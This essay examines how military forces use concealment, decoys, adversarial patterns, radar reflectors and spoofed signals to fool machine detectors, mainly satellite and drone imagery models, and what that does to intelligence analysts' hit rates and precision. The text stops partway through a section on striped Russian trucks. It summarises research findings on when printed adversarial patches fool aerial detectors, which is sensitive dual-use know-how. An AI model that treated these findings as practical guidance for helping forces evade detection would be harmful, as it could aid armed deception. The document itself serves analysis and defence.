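# Enemy denial and deception against machine detectors that intelligence analysts cannot question

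## Denial, deception and detectors that cannot be questioned

Denial and deception is the intelligence profession's name for what a state or an armed group does to keep foreign sensors and analysts from learning the truth about it. A missile brigade that expects a satellite overhead can move its launchers into sheds and park dummies in the open. For most of the history of overhead reconnaissance, it had to fool an image interpreter, a specialist who studies pictures and reports what is in them. Intelligence services now collect far more imagery and signals than people can look at, so they run trained models over the data and have people review what the models pick out. The brigade now has to fool a model as well, and analysts often cannot find out why the model picked something out.

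### Denial and deception

In *The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline*, the former CIA analyst James Bruce (2020) defines denial as activity meant to eliminate or weaken an opponent's intelligence collection. He defines deception as putting false or misleading information into intelligence channels to influence the resulting judgments. He adds that the information may even be true, as long as someone has tailored it. For example, a real launcher driven into the open just as a satellite is due can deceive as well as a dummy. Deception aims to make the opponent believe something untrue or to leave him unable to tell what is true.

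Concealment, the simplest method of denial, uses means such as a tunnel, a shed or radio silence to put the object out of the sensor's reach. Camouflage leaves the object in view but makes it hard to tell from its surroundings. A decoy is a fake object or emitter that the deceiver wants the opponent to mistake for a real one. Spoofing feeds false signals to a sensor or reporting system, as when a ship broadcasts a false position. Against trained models, deceivers can also use adversarial patterns, which are computed specifically to make a model err.

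Most real cases mix denial and deception. From the late 1940s the Soviet Union dug wartime command bunkers deep underground near Chekhov and Sharapovo, outside Moscow (denial), and made the surface buildings look like research facilities (deception). According to Bruce, a US Air Force group worked out the sites' true purpose only in the early 1980s, by comparing ten years of images.

Military planners also sort deceptions by whether they reduce or increase the enemy's uncertainty. According to the U.S. Army field manual *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019), ambiguity-decreasing deception leaves the enemy commander "especially certain and very wrong". The Allies did this in 1944 by reinforcing Hitler's belief that they would invade France at the Pas de Calais. Ambiguity-increasing deception gives the commander several plausible stories, so that he hesitates or spreads his forces thin.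 A brigade that wants to move its launchers north undetected might leave convincing dummies in its southern garrison to plant one false belief, or it might scatter forty dummies over a dozen valleys to leave the enemy unsure which launchers are real.

The choice between increasing and decreasing an enemy's ambiguity depends partly on what the deceiver knows. The U.S. Army manual rates ambiguity-decreasing deception harder to plan because it requires detailed knowledge of the enemy's intelligence systems. Increasing ambiguity presumably requires less. Geist and Blumenthal (2019) made a related argument in *Military Deception*. They expected artificial intelligence to favor hiders because a force can model itself thoroughly from its own operations, while the people looking for it must work from noisy and possibly faked data. They thought well-designed ambiguity could make sensor data unintelligible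 to both software and analysts. Their short essay was a forecast and was not based on an experiment.

In Army doctrine, the target of a deception is usually an enemy decision maker, though deception in support of operations security targets only foreign intelligence organizations. Sensors are conduits that carry information to the target, and a filter is anything along the way that aggregates or biases that information. A detector, a trained model that marks objects of interest in sensor data, fits this definition of a filter.

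### From image to report

Software of this kind predates the current enthusiasm for it. *Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (2020), a paper on a Lockheed Martin system, links the field to wartime radar and the detection of enemy bombers. Modern versions search very large images and monitor "watch boxes" over sites of interest.

The example from here on is a model that searches satellite images for missile launchers. In *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion*, Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020) built several such models and used them to search about 90,000 square kilometers of southeastern China. Their neural networks are now outdated, but the team published unusually complete numbers for a military target, and the arithmetic of scores and errors is the same for a newer model.

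To train the launcher detector, the team cut small squares, called chips, from images of Chinese missile sites outside the search area. Each chip covered 32 by 32 meters. 2,733 chips showed a transporter erector launcher, the vehicle that carries missiles and raises them to fire, and 2,272 showed nearby ground without one. During training, the network outputs a number for each chip. The training software compares that number with the label a person gave the chip, then slightly adjusts the network's internal weights to shrink the difference, and repeats this many times.

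The detector learns to recognize launchers from example image chips rather than a written description, so its decision can depend on anything that separates the launcher chips from the empty ones, including the concrete under the vehicle. The study contains a hint of this. When the team added empty launch pads and missiles to the "no launcher" examples, the share of launchers that the detector found in validation fell from 99.7 to 97.5 percent. Cannaday and colleagues interpret the drop as a side effect of making the network ignore the background. The "no launcher" examples also became about four times as numerous, so the pads may not explain all of the drop.

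For each detection in a new image, a detector returns a location, a class (here, "launcher") and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. People often read the score as the chance that the detection is right. The software reports detections that score above a set threshold and drops the rest. Cannaday and colleagues ran a detector for whole missile sites over 19.7 million overlapping image chips and kept those that scored above 0.9. They grouped the remaining 2,079 chips into 354 candidate sites, 16 of which were real.

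A real target that the detector does not report is a miss, and a report with no real target behind it is a false alarm. Two ratios summarize them:

- Hit rate = real targets reported ÷ all real targets. Here 16 ÷ 16, or 100 percent.
- Precision = real targets reported ÷ all reports. Here 16 ÷ 354, or 4.5 percent.

So more than 95 percent of the candidates were wrong, although every one rested on scores above 0.9. False alarms outnumbered real missile sites because the sites are so rare. In validation, the same detector had wrongly flagged only 0.25 percent of the chips without a missile site, but over 19.7 million chips that rate would yield about 49,000 false alarms. The strict threshold and the grouping cut the number to 338.

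The team then ran the detectors for launchers, missiles and launch pads over each candidate and combined the results in a small second network.

| What the software used | Sites reported | Real | Missed | False alarms | Hit rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site detector alone | 354 | 16 | 0 | 338 | 100% | 4.5% |
| With grouped component detections | 55 | 16 | 0 | 39 | 100% | 29.1% |
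| With raw component detections | 26 | 15 | 1 | 11 | 93.8% | 57.7% |

The version whose reports were mostly right missed a missile site. The team noted that when targets are this rare, a searcher will often accept more false alarms to avoid missing one. But people have to review the false alarms, and Cannaday and colleagues warned that large numbers of them cause "error fatigue" and give analysts a low opinion of the software.

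The perfect hit rate also deserves some suspicion. It covers only the sixteen known sites, two of which were discovered only through an earlier machine search of the same coast. A site hidden well enough is not among the known sites, so successful denial does not lower the measured hit rate. The study also reports no trials with decoys or camouflage, which is reasonable because its subject was search over large areas.

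### What an analyst can ask

Suppose a detector reports a launcher in a wooded valley with a score of 0.97. If a human interpreter had reported it, the analyst could ask which features she relied on, what else it could be, and what would change her mind. She might point to the vehicle's length and the shape of the tube on its back, but concede that it could be a crane or a logging truck. To decide, she might want a radar image, or an image of the valley from last month to check for tracks. She might also volunteer that the vehicle seems oddly easy to see, a kind of doubt the detector has no output for. The U.S. Army manual warns deceivers that intelligence staffs distrust whatever comes to them too easily.

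A detector is opaque if the analyst cannot examine or question its reasons for a particular detection. The analyst can usefully move the threshold, order another image or run a different model, but none of these steps explains why the detector gave a score of 0.97. The analyst may also not have time to consider the reasons. In the earlier search of the Chinese coast, reviewers went through roughly 2,100 candidates in about 42 minutes, or 1.2 seconds each.

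Developers have tried to supply the missing reasons in several forms.

A saliency map is a heatmap laid over the image to show which regions most influenced the network's output. It might highlight the vehicle or the concrete beside it, but the analyst still has to guess how the network used that region.

Explanation by similar examples retrieves the training images closest to the new one in the model's internal representation. An analyst checking a possible launcher, for example, sees it next to a few known launchers and judges the resemblance himself.

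Explanation by named concepts measures how much a detector's output depended on features that people have words for, such as "missile tube" or "launch pad". Developers usually choose these concepts in advance, so the explanation cannot show that the detector relied on a feature they left out.

A written rationale is text in which a language model gives reasons for a detection. It looks most like the interpreter's reply, but it can be fluent and plausible without describing the computation that produced the score.

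### What American standards require

US analysts already have a rule about deceptive sources. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, sets the standards for finished analysis in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). According to the Belfer Center (2024) at Harvard, these standards grew out of a law that took up the findings of the commissions on the September 11 attacks and on weapons of mass destruction.

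Under the directive, analysts must describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods. The factors that affect quality "can include accuracy and completeness, possible denial and deception", along with the age of the information and technical elements of its collection. Because the wording is "can include", a source description may cover deception, but the directive does not require every product to do so.

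Other parts of Directive 203 resemble the questions to the interpreter. Analysts must assess plausible alternative hypotheses and, where appropriate, name the indicators that would change their judgment. An analyst who relies on an opaque detector has to supply both the alternatives and the indicators himself.

The directive also sets standard terms for probability, and detectors' confidence scores fit them badly. On the ODNI scale, 80 to 95 percent is "very likely" and 95 to 99 percent is "almost certain". Someone who took the scores in the Chinese search at face value would have applied one of these terms to each of the 354 candidates. Only 4.5 percent turned out to be real, a share in the band the directive labels "almost no chance". The directive also distinguishes the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for a judgment. A detector's "confidence" is neither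 until someone has checked it against results from similar terrain and targets.

In January 2025 the office extended the standards to AI through Intelligence Community Directive 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Agencies must design and deploy AI, where relevant, so that staff can still meet Directive 203 and its companion on sourcing. Staff must be able to "review, challenge, and reject or replace" what a system recommends, and they remain accountable for the analysis. Agencies must also keep testing for unexpected shifts in performance. But the directive does not require a system to give reasons for its recommendations, and it does not mention denial or deception. The closest the U.S. Code comes to addressing denial and deception is a provision on policies for when agencies should test models against techniques meant to undermine them.

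Newer measures have not closed the gap. Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies' AI adoption* (2026) described a policy framework and standards, still in preparation in March, that are meant to speed adoption. The U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill that the intelligence committee reported in May, would put the analytic standards into law and require labels on AI outputs that feed lethal targeting. Its sourcing clause keeps the duty to describe quality and credibility but drops the list of factors, including the words "denial and deception".

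The CIA has not settled the matter either. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It* attributes open questions to the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, including what level of confidence should accompany a machine-generated insight.

An American analyst may reject the 0.97 from the wooded valley but has little guidance on when to do so. To decide well, he would need to know whether the detector's past accuracy holds once the brigade knows that analysts are using a detector. One rule in the Chinese study required at least three groups of launcher detections within 150 meters because that suited the sites in the training images, but a brigade can park differently next year. He would need to know whether the detector gives any sign, such as a lower score, when it mistakes a dummy for a launcher, or returns the same 0.97 it would give a real one.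 He would also need to know whether a heatmap or a paragraph of reasons from the software would make him any better at telling dummies from real launchers.

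## How targets hide from detectors and feed them fakes

The missile brigade can try to make the detector miss a real launcher or flag a dummy. People usually review what the detector flags, so a dummy has to fool both the detector and a person, though that person may look for only a second or two. Few people look at images in which the detector found nothing, so a launcher can go unreported even though anyone who opened the image would see it at once.

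| Method | What changes in the data | Usual error | Would the same data fool a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealment (shed, net, trees) | Little or nothing of the target reaches the sensor | Miss | Yes, unless tracks or other traces remain |
| Adversarial pattern | The target stays visible, with a computed pattern on or beside it | Miss, sometimes with false alarms | Rarely, because the pattern tends to stand out |
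| Radar reflector | A bright point masks an object or imitates one | Miss or false alarm | Partly: a person sees that something is there but may not know what |
| Decoy | A fake target produces data like a real one's | False alarm | Often |
| Spoofed position or radio signal | A false report joins the true ones | False alarm in one place, often a miss in another | Usually, without a second source |

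In 2022 the RAND Corporation published experiments on hiding from cameras, radar and eavesdroppers. The main report is *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, a technical paper by Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), covers the camera tests in more detail. The detectors are now old, but the methods that failed did so mostly because of distance and printing.

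### Ordinary concealment

Neither a detector nor an interpreter can see a launcher inside a shed, but the interpreter may notice fresh tracks leading to the door. A detector trained only to separate launchers from empty ground will not report the tracks.

Partial cover also hinders detectors, sometimes by accident. When Hartnett and colleagues filmed a Jeep from a drone in the California desert, dust from its wheels, glare and overhanging trees all interfered with their detectors.

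Synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image from radar echoes, works at night and can penetrate vegetation, so a net that hides a launcher from a camera may not hide it from radar. A hill between the radar and the launcher would hide it, but Zhang and colleagues rejected that method as impractical because the hider cannot choose the radar's viewing angle.

Hartnett and colleagues argue that a computed attack matters only where no easier or more effective method is available. In their example, a printed pattern may hide a stop sign from a self-driving car, but so will a plastic sheet. The brigade could likewise cover a vehicle with a tarpaulin, so a pattern would be worth the trouble mainly for one that has to stay uncovered, for instance because it is moving or about to fire.

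### Adversarial patterns on a screen

Someone with a copy of a network can calculate which small changes to an image's pixel values would push the network's output furthest toward an error. Without a copy, they can train a substitute, calculate the changes on that, and hope they also work on the real network.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much the copy helps an attacker. They trained a small classifier on a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, such as cars, trucks and ships. The classifier labeled 73 percent of new images correctly. They then altered the images digitally, varying how much the imagined attacker knew.

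| What the attacker had | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| A copy of the model | 8% |
| Its training data and its design | 10% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Random guessing among ten equally common classes would be right 10 percent of the time. An attacker who knew nothing about the model could reduce its accuracy most of the way to that level, and keeping the model secret preserved only ten percentage points of accuracy. One proposed defense, splitting the training data among three models so that the defender could replace a stolen one, made things worse. Each model was weaker because it was trained on less data, and accuracy under the no-knowledge attack was only 10 to 12 percent.

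The researchers warned that results would vary with the model. The photographs were also so uniform that the attacker's substitute may have resembled the real classifier unusually closely. When the researchers blurred the attacker's training images to imitate a different sensor, accuracy under attack rose only from 18 to 20 percent.

These attacks changed every pixel of an image after it was taken. The brigade cannot do that to a foreign satellite's images without breaking into the network that carries them, and an intruder with that access could do more damage in other ways. From the ground, the brigade can only change the scene, so the pattern has to survive printing, sunlight, distance and the camera.

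### Adversarial patterns on paper

For the drone test, the RAND researchers computed patterns to fool detectors whose workings they knew completely, then printed the patterns on sheets up to four feet square. They fixed some sheets to the Jeep's roof and laid others along its route. A drone followed the Jeep at heights up to 400 feet and recorded 22 video sequences.

They first tested the patterns digitally by pasting them into existing images. They measured the effect mainly in average precision, a summary score that falls when a detector misses targets and when its confident reports are wrong. The larger pattern cut a car detector's score from 0.45 to zero and a Humvee detector's from 0.71 to 0.02. Zhang and colleagues describe this as reducing detection rates to nearly zero, which is true for the cars but misleading for the Humvees. The technical paper also gives average recall, which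 depends on how many real targets the detector boxed and how accurately, but not on false alarms. Average recall fell from 0.62 to 0.01 for cars, but only from 0.77 to 0.73 for Humvees. The pattern had mostly surrounded the Humvee with false alarms, and the cluttered screen would have given an analyst a reason to look closer.

The two RAND publications differ on how well the printed patches worked. According to Zhang and colleagues, the patches disturbed the detectors at low altitude, where a detector might report the Jeep as two objects, but stopped working above about 100 feet. Hartnett and colleagues reported finding no frame in which the patches worked as intended. Both accounts can be true if reporting one Jeep as two objects does not count as success, and the patches did not make the Jeep vanish in either account.

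The likely cause was size. Even on a screen, shrinking the pattern or the image around it to 89.5 percent of its original size removed the effect. One of the patterns, computed for satellite images, would have covered a square of ground 48 meters on a side, and the team printed it about forty times smaller in each direction. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a working pattern might have to be as large as a football field, which is too large for a moving vehicle and hard for a person to overlook.

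The test was limited to one vehicle at one site. The researchers had also adapted their detectors from existing ones with few resources, and had computed only one pattern to tolerate changes in size.

Du, Chen and colleagues in Australia had already obtained a different result in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021). They laid printed sheets of about 1.2 by 0.8 meters on car roofs and filmed the cars from a tenth floor 40 meters up and from a drone at 60 meters, both higher than RAND's 100 feet. The scores for two parked cars fell from above 0.9 to 0.315 and 0.396, so software with a threshold of 0.5 would not have reported either car. Average scores fell by between a quarter and four-fifths across the cars and lighting conditions.

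Both attackers knew the detector, but the Australian one also knew the scene. Du and colleagues computed each pattern from hundreds of photographs of the same street or car park, taken from the height at which they would later film. RAND derived its patterns from other collections of images and then filmed from changing heights. A force that expects a particular drone at a particular height over a particular road might achieve a result similar to the Australian team's. Such patterns look much less promising against satellites. At 30 centimeters per pixel, the resolution of the satellite images that RAND used, the Australian roof sheet would be about four pixels long and three wide, which leaves almost no room for a pattern.

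### What later tests added

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) compared strips laid on the ground around a car with a sheet on its roof. In simulations, the strips lowered the car's detection score by 86 percent and the sheet lowered it by 73 percent. Outdoors, the roof sheet worked better. Cars with a roof sheet on the side street kept between 20 and 34 percent of their score, while cars surrounded by strips kept 43 and 75 percent. Woo and Lee suggest that strips depend on exact alignment with the car, while a roof sheet moves with it.

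Woo and Lee's outdoor figures are identical to those of Du and colleagues, whom they cite as the source, so they add no new evidence. Woo and Lee repeated only the simulated half of the experiment. The conclusion that anyone who chose a placement by simulation would have chosen the wrong one still rests on one outdoor experiment with three cars.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, tested how much of an attack's success comes from the pattern. They measured which colors their printer could produce, computed decals within that range, and compared each with an ordinary decal of the same size. In simulation, the computed decals made four detectors lose between 3 and 7 percent of the vehicles they had found before, compared with 1 to 5 percent for the ordinary decals. The computed pattern added at most 2.6 percentage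 points, and at least half of the apparent success came from having any object on the roof. Models that label every pixel instead of drawing boxes were easier to fool, and against one of them the computed decal outperformed the ordinary one by 60 percentage points.

The researchers then printed a decal, stuck it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed each vehicle with and without it. In the 21 pairs that matched the simulated range of heights, the detector found the vehicle every time. A decal with a true success rate of 13.3 percent would still fail 21 times in a row about one time in twenty (0.867²¹ ≈ 0.05), so 13.3 percent is the 95 percent upper bound on the success rate. The simulated rate for similar views was 12.1 percent, just below that bound. The experiment therefore detected no transfer from simulation to the printed decal but could not rule it out.

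Even that bound is too favorable to the defender, because the 21 pairs came from seven camera positions and photographs from the same position tend to give the same result. Counting each position as a single trial raises the bound to about 0.35. Shrestha and colleagues also warn against applying the bound to full-size vehicles outdoors.

Toy vehicles are common in this research. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) reports tests in a driving simulator and "real-world" tests on 1:24 scale models of an Audi.

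A conspicuous pattern still works against a detector wherever no person is looking, but people remain a problem for the hider. *VFACamou* (2026), a paper on clothing meant to hide soldiers from drones, describes existing patterns as easy for people to see and proposes one that also blends into the terrain. It reports large drops in detection. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) builds its patterns from a small palette closer to that of army camouflage, but explicitly does not claim that they would hide anyone in the field. If these efforts succeed, hiders will be able to fool both machines and people with the same pattern.

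### One exposure every 3.3 seconds

Zhang and colleagues also argued that good software could track a moving vehicle even if a pattern hid it in 99 percent of video frames. At 30 frames a second, the detector would still find the vehicle once in every 100 frames, or every 3.3 seconds.

The arithmetic is right if the frames are independent. The chance of at least one detection in *n* frames is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or 63 percent after 3.3 seconds and 95 percent after ten. The report states the independence assumption in a note, but it fits video poorly. Consecutive frames show the same vehicle from almost the same angle in the same light, so a pattern that works in one will probably work in the next.

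The outdoor tests support the same conclusion. In the car park filmed by Du and colleagues, a blue car in the shade kept 21 percent of its detection score and a white car in the sun kept 75 percent. Paint and sunlight barely change from one frame to the next in video shot at thirty frames a second. If the view must change for five seconds before the pattern gets a fresh chance to fail, the average wait for a detection grows from 3.3 seconds to more than eight minutes. In the extreme case, the pattern fails throughout one flight in a hundred and works throughout the rest.

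Someone also has to recognize the brief detection as real. At its false-alarm rate of 0.25 percent, the Chinese site detector would produce a false report about every 13 seconds on video of a patch of empty ground.

The argument mostly fails for a satellite. A single image gives the detector one chance, so the 99 percent pattern hides the launcher 99 times in 100. With one usable image a day, the average wait for a detection would be 100 days, and the brigade could have moved by then. The argument is good for a drone that circles a vehicle and sees it from many angles, but weak for a drone that watches from a fixed position. No printed pattern has come close to 99 percent at satellite distance.

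### Radar reflectors

Targets hide from radar by changing the echoes it receives. A corner reflector is a set of metal faces at right angles that sends a radar pulse straight back to its source. A reflector only a foot wide can return as much energy as an object with a radar cross section of 500 square meters, and it appears in the image as a bright spot that can hide nearby objects.

Zhang and colleagues trained a detector to find and identify ten types of military vehicle in radar images, then added simulated reflectors at the centers of the vehicles. Average precision fell from 57 to 32 percent. Reflectors scattered at random had no measurable effect, so the detector apparently did not mistake the bright spots for vehicles often enough to lower its precision. After the team retrained the detector on images with reflectors, average precision recovered to 56 percent.

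The recovery depends on the defender knowing about the reflectors and having labeled examples of vehicles underneath them. The RAND team had both because it had placed the reflectors itself. An intelligence service would first have to work out why its detector was detecting fewer launchers. The team did not test reflectors large enough to obscure a vehicle entirely, but it expected them to work against both software and people.

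Small reflectors can attract attention because they appear as very bright points on radar. Interpreters know that such points are usually man-made, and simple software can find them without any training. The brigade may have stopped the detector from identifying a launcher but given the analyst a reason to order a photograph. Transmitters that send false echoes back to the radar could in principle fool both people and machines by hiding objects or inserting fake ones anywhere in the scene. Zhang and colleagues left those to specialists because using them requires tracking the radar accurately.

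### Decoys

The RAND report covers only hiding and leaves decoys for later work. It does say that decoys would serve to occupy the people who check detections, perhaps until they stop using the detector. The clearest current example of a decoy involves a radar reflector.

Since 2024, Russia has sent unarmed drones into Ukraine alongside armed ones. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, describes two types, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Both carry a Luneburg lens, a small device that returns a strong radar echo, so they look enough like an armed Shahed on radar that defenders treat them as a threat. Maurin relays media reports that decoys made up half of the drones in these attacks. He links to a report by the Ukrainian news agency Ukrinform whose headline gives the share as about 40 percent.

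Either figure shows how decoys can lower a detector's precision without changing its hit rate. Suppose a radar classifier reports every Shahed and also mistakes every decoy for one. Its hit rate is 100 percent, but its precision is 50 or 60 percent, depending on whose count is right. If the brigade hides six launchers among forty good dummies, a detector that reports all 46 objects as launchers still finds every real one, but only 13 percent of its reports are correct.

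According to Maurin, one of these decoy drones costs less than $10,000, while a Western surface-to-air interceptor costs from several hundred thousand to several million dollars. A defender who fires at a decoy may therefore spend dozens of times what the attacker did. Ukraine has responded with interceptor drones that cost about $2,500 each. A Ukrainian company also makes a long-range decoy to exhaust Russian air defenses.

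This evidence shows that air defenders often have to act against decoys, not that decoys fool trained models. A crew may fire at an object it suspects is a decoy because people could die if it is an armed drone. Maurin fought at Pokrovsk and has a commercial interest in decoys, since he founded Fog Defence, a company that develops them. Even so, he calls their effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". He expects that a new fake signature may work at first, but that a system trained on confirmed examples will later recognize it. He also hypothesizes that a decoy the classifier rejects might still use up computing capacity or an analyst's attention.

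Soldiers in Ukraine also set out dummy vehicles and dummy soldiers, which may affect people and detectors differently. A drone pilot who watches a figure for a minute will wonder why it never moves. Object detectors, as Zhang and colleagues note, break video into still frames, and a still frame doesn't show whether a figure is moving. A detector may do better when a fake has a small, consistent flaw that a tired person would overlook, such as incorrect wheel spacing.

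A deceiver might also fake a picture instead of building a physical decoy. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) discusses generated images as a replacement for mock airbases and dummy tanks. Errors such as the wrong number of axles used to give away generated vehicles, but tools that fit the image to a given outline have made such errors less likely. Researchers have also produced artificial satellite images of Scotland from real map data. To get such an image to an analyst, the deceiver would have to insert it into the opponent's supply of satellite images, which the paper treats as hypothetical. Fakes can reach an analyst more easily through a channel that already accepts material from strangers, such as social media.

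### False positions and false voices

Ship-tracking data can also be faked. Large ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio through the Automatic Identification System, which exists to prevent collisions. Each ship's own equipment supplies the position, and the message contains nothing to verify it. A crew can transmit a false position, or someone else can send the ship false satellite-navigation signals so that it broadcasts a wrong position even though its crew isn't trying to deceive anyone.

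Software that searches these broadcasts for suspicious behavior receives a fake track that looks like any other. It may raise a false alarm at the reported position and miss the ship at its actual one. A person reading the same track would do no better. A simple rule can catch crude fakes that place ships on dry land or have them cross an ocean in an hour. Catching a plausible fake requires a second source, such as a satellite image of the reported position.

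Someone hiding in voice traffic has more choices. Zhang and colleagues tested a speaker identification program on recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers. It named the right speaker 82 percent of the time. Adding faint computed noise, the audio counterpart of an adversarial pattern, reduced that to 70 percent. Plain static reduced it to 56 percent, and recording at a lower sampling rate reduced it to 32 percent. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the cruder methods, because the computed noise came from a technique for fooling transcription software, not speaker identification.

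The team also fooled transcription software by adding computed noise to a recording of someone saying "we plan on retreating". The software transcribed it as "continue forward", while a listener heard nothing odd. The attack failed over an actual radio link because ordinary noise covered the computed noise. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless judged that audio attacks might be approaching practical use, a less reassuring conclusion than the one they reached about images. They cite work by another team whose attacks succeeded 70 to 100 percent of the time when played through a loudspeaker, though in a quiet room.

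Deceiving a human listener can be even simpler. On January 5, 2025, at a command post in Pokrovsk, Maurin pretended over the radio to be calling for help from a trench whose status his side did not know. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers coming out of a bunker there to check the position, with an unarmed third person who was apparently a prisoner. Maurin's side now knew who held the trench. The soldiers had acted on what they heard, whereas a machine that only measured where the transmission came from would presumably have placed it somewhere else.

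### Whether AI favors the hider

Zhang and colleagues concluded that computed attacks for hiding objects pose less risk to the US military than the academic literature implies, because adversaries usually have cheaper and more practical ways to hide them. Three years earlier, Geist and Blumenthal, who also worked at RAND, had argued that AI would help the deceiver more than the side trying to detect the deception.

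The 2022 report tested whether a computed pattern can hide a real object from a detector, whereas Geist and Blumenthal wrote mostly about automated planners, which they called "fog of war machines", that would combine decoys, fake signal traffic and carefully arranged real equipment. They thought that deception had rarely dominated warfare because people planned it haphazardly, and that software could make it systematic. One method they discussed uses one network to generate fakes and another to detect them, with each improving by learning from the other. This could produce convincing fake sensor signatures of important military targets.

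The evidence on patterns since 2022 mostly supports Zhang and colleagues, at least for satellites. Printed patterns have lowered detectors' scores when the camera was a few tens of meters away and the patterns' makers knew the detector, the place and the camera's height. In a careful comparison, Shrestha and colleagues found that most of the remaining effect on detectors came from covering part of the vehicle. Commanders would do better to spend money on sheds and nets before patterns.

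Geist and Blumenthal's wider forecast remains untested. Decoys are clearly effective in Ukraine, but the Russian ones are foam and wood with a radar lens inside, and their success owes little or nothing to AI. They show that fakes can be cheaper than the response to them, which was already true of inflatable tanks. Supporting the forecast would require evidence that machine-planned deception works better than ordinary deception against a current detector and the people who check its reports.

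Researchers disagree about how well a defender can learn from a deception. Zhang and colleagues point out that every false alarm gives the defender a new training example, and they consider it easy to update a model against an attack once someone has noticed it. Geist and Blumenthal expect the deceiver to hinder this learning by mixing fake features into his genuine signals, so that the defender never collects a clean set of real examples.

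Which of them is right probably depends on whether the defender ever learns the truth. Ukrainian air defenders can inspect a drone's wreckage to see whether it carried a warhead. Analysts watching a missile brigade in peacetime have no wreckage, so they may not find out for years which of its launchers were real. If the detector misses a launcher, they get no example to learn from.

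## Why a good record stops predicting once the target adapts

A test score is an average over the cases in the test. If a detector found 90 percent of the launchers in its test images, it will find about 90 percent in new images too, provided the new images could have come from the same pool, with similar vehicles, ground, weather and sensors in similar proportions. More testing makes the figure more precise, but only for that pool. With 2,000 test launchers, the margin of error is about 1.3 percentage points, but that margin doesn't account for changes after the test, such as the brigade putting half its launchers under nets.

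Conditions can also change by accident, as when snow falls or a new satellite comes into service, but an opponent looks for the detector's weak points. Suppose a detector always misses launchers parked against a warehouse wall. If one launcher in a hundred is parked there during testing, the flaw lowers the hit rate by about one percentage point, and the testers may never notice it. A brigade that discovers the flaw can park every launcher against a warehouse. The test score was correct and the detector hasn't changed, but the score no longer predicts the hit rate because the brigade now chooses where the launchers are parked.

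### Twenty launchers and some decoys

In this invented example, a detector searches 1,000 sites, 20 of which hold a launcher. Its hit rate is 90 percent, so it detects 18 of the launchers. It also raises a false alarm at 1 percent of the 980 empty sites, or about 10. The analyst gets about 28 reports, and about 65 percent of them are right.

The brigade then hides 10 launchers well enough that the detector finds only 20 percent of them, and sets up decoys at 9 of the empty sites. The detector reports 80 percent of the decoys. The last column shows what happens if the brigade sets up 40 decoys instead.

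| | Before | 10 hidden, 9 decoys | 10 hidden, 40 decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers reported | 18 | 11 | 11 |
| Decoys reported | 0 | 7.2 | 32 |
| Empty sites reported | 9.8 | 9.7 | 9.4 |
| All reports | 27.8 | 27.9 | 52.4 |
| Hit rate | 90% | 55% | 55% |
| Precision | 65% | 39% | 21% |

With nine decoys, the analyst still gets about 28 reports. Hiding alone would have cut the number to 21, and decoys alone would have raised it to 35. Either change might have made someone curious, but together they cancel out. The brigade does not need to match the numbers exactly, because the count typically varies by about three from one search to the next by chance. Forty decoys nearly double the count, which gives the analyst some warning, although the analyst could also conclude that the brigade has received more launchers.

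### How far a report should move belief

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a report should change an analyst's mind. It is the chance of a report at a site with a launcher divided by the chance of a report at a site without one. Before the brigade adapted, the ratio was 0.90 ÷ 0.01 = 90.

To use it, the analyst starts with the odds before any report. If 20 sites have launchers and 980 don't, those odds are 1 to 49. Multiplying by 90 gives odds of 90 to 49, or the 65 percent probability in the table.

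After the brigade hides 10 launchers and sets up 9 decoys, the chance of a report at a launcher site falls to 0.55. The chance at a site without a launcher rises to 0.017, because some of those sites now have decoys. The ratio of the two chances drops to 32, and the probability that a reported site has a launcher drops to 39 percent. With 40 decoys, the ratio is 13 and the probability is 21 percent.

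Launchers are exactly as rare as before, so the whole fall comes from the reports having become weaker evidence. Even the weakest report still raises the chance of a launcher at a site from 2 percent to 21 percent, and the brigade would need about 670 decoys to make a report useless. Most of the harm comes from the analyst not knowing that the ratio has changed. He keeps multiplying the odds by 90, so he puts the chance of a launcher at 65 percent when it is really 21 percent.

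The lack of a report also becomes less reassuring. About one unreported site in 486 holds a launcher at first, compared with one in 108 after the brigade adapts.

Searching again helps much less after the brigade adapts. Suppose the analyst keeps only sites the detector reports in both of two sets of images, and its errors on the two sets are independent. Before the brigade adapted, this would have raised precision from 65 to 99 percent, because random false alarms rarely recur at the same place. With 40 decoys, it raises precision only from 21 to 25 percent, because the decoys are still there when the second set is taken.

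### The striped trucks

Russian supply trucks were a public example of such a change in the early summer of 2026. From late May, photographs on social media showed trucks in Ukraine with bold stripes. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes two patterns on Ural and KamAZ trucks, roughly straight zebra stripes and leaflike swirls. Both covered most of the vehicle, including the wheels.

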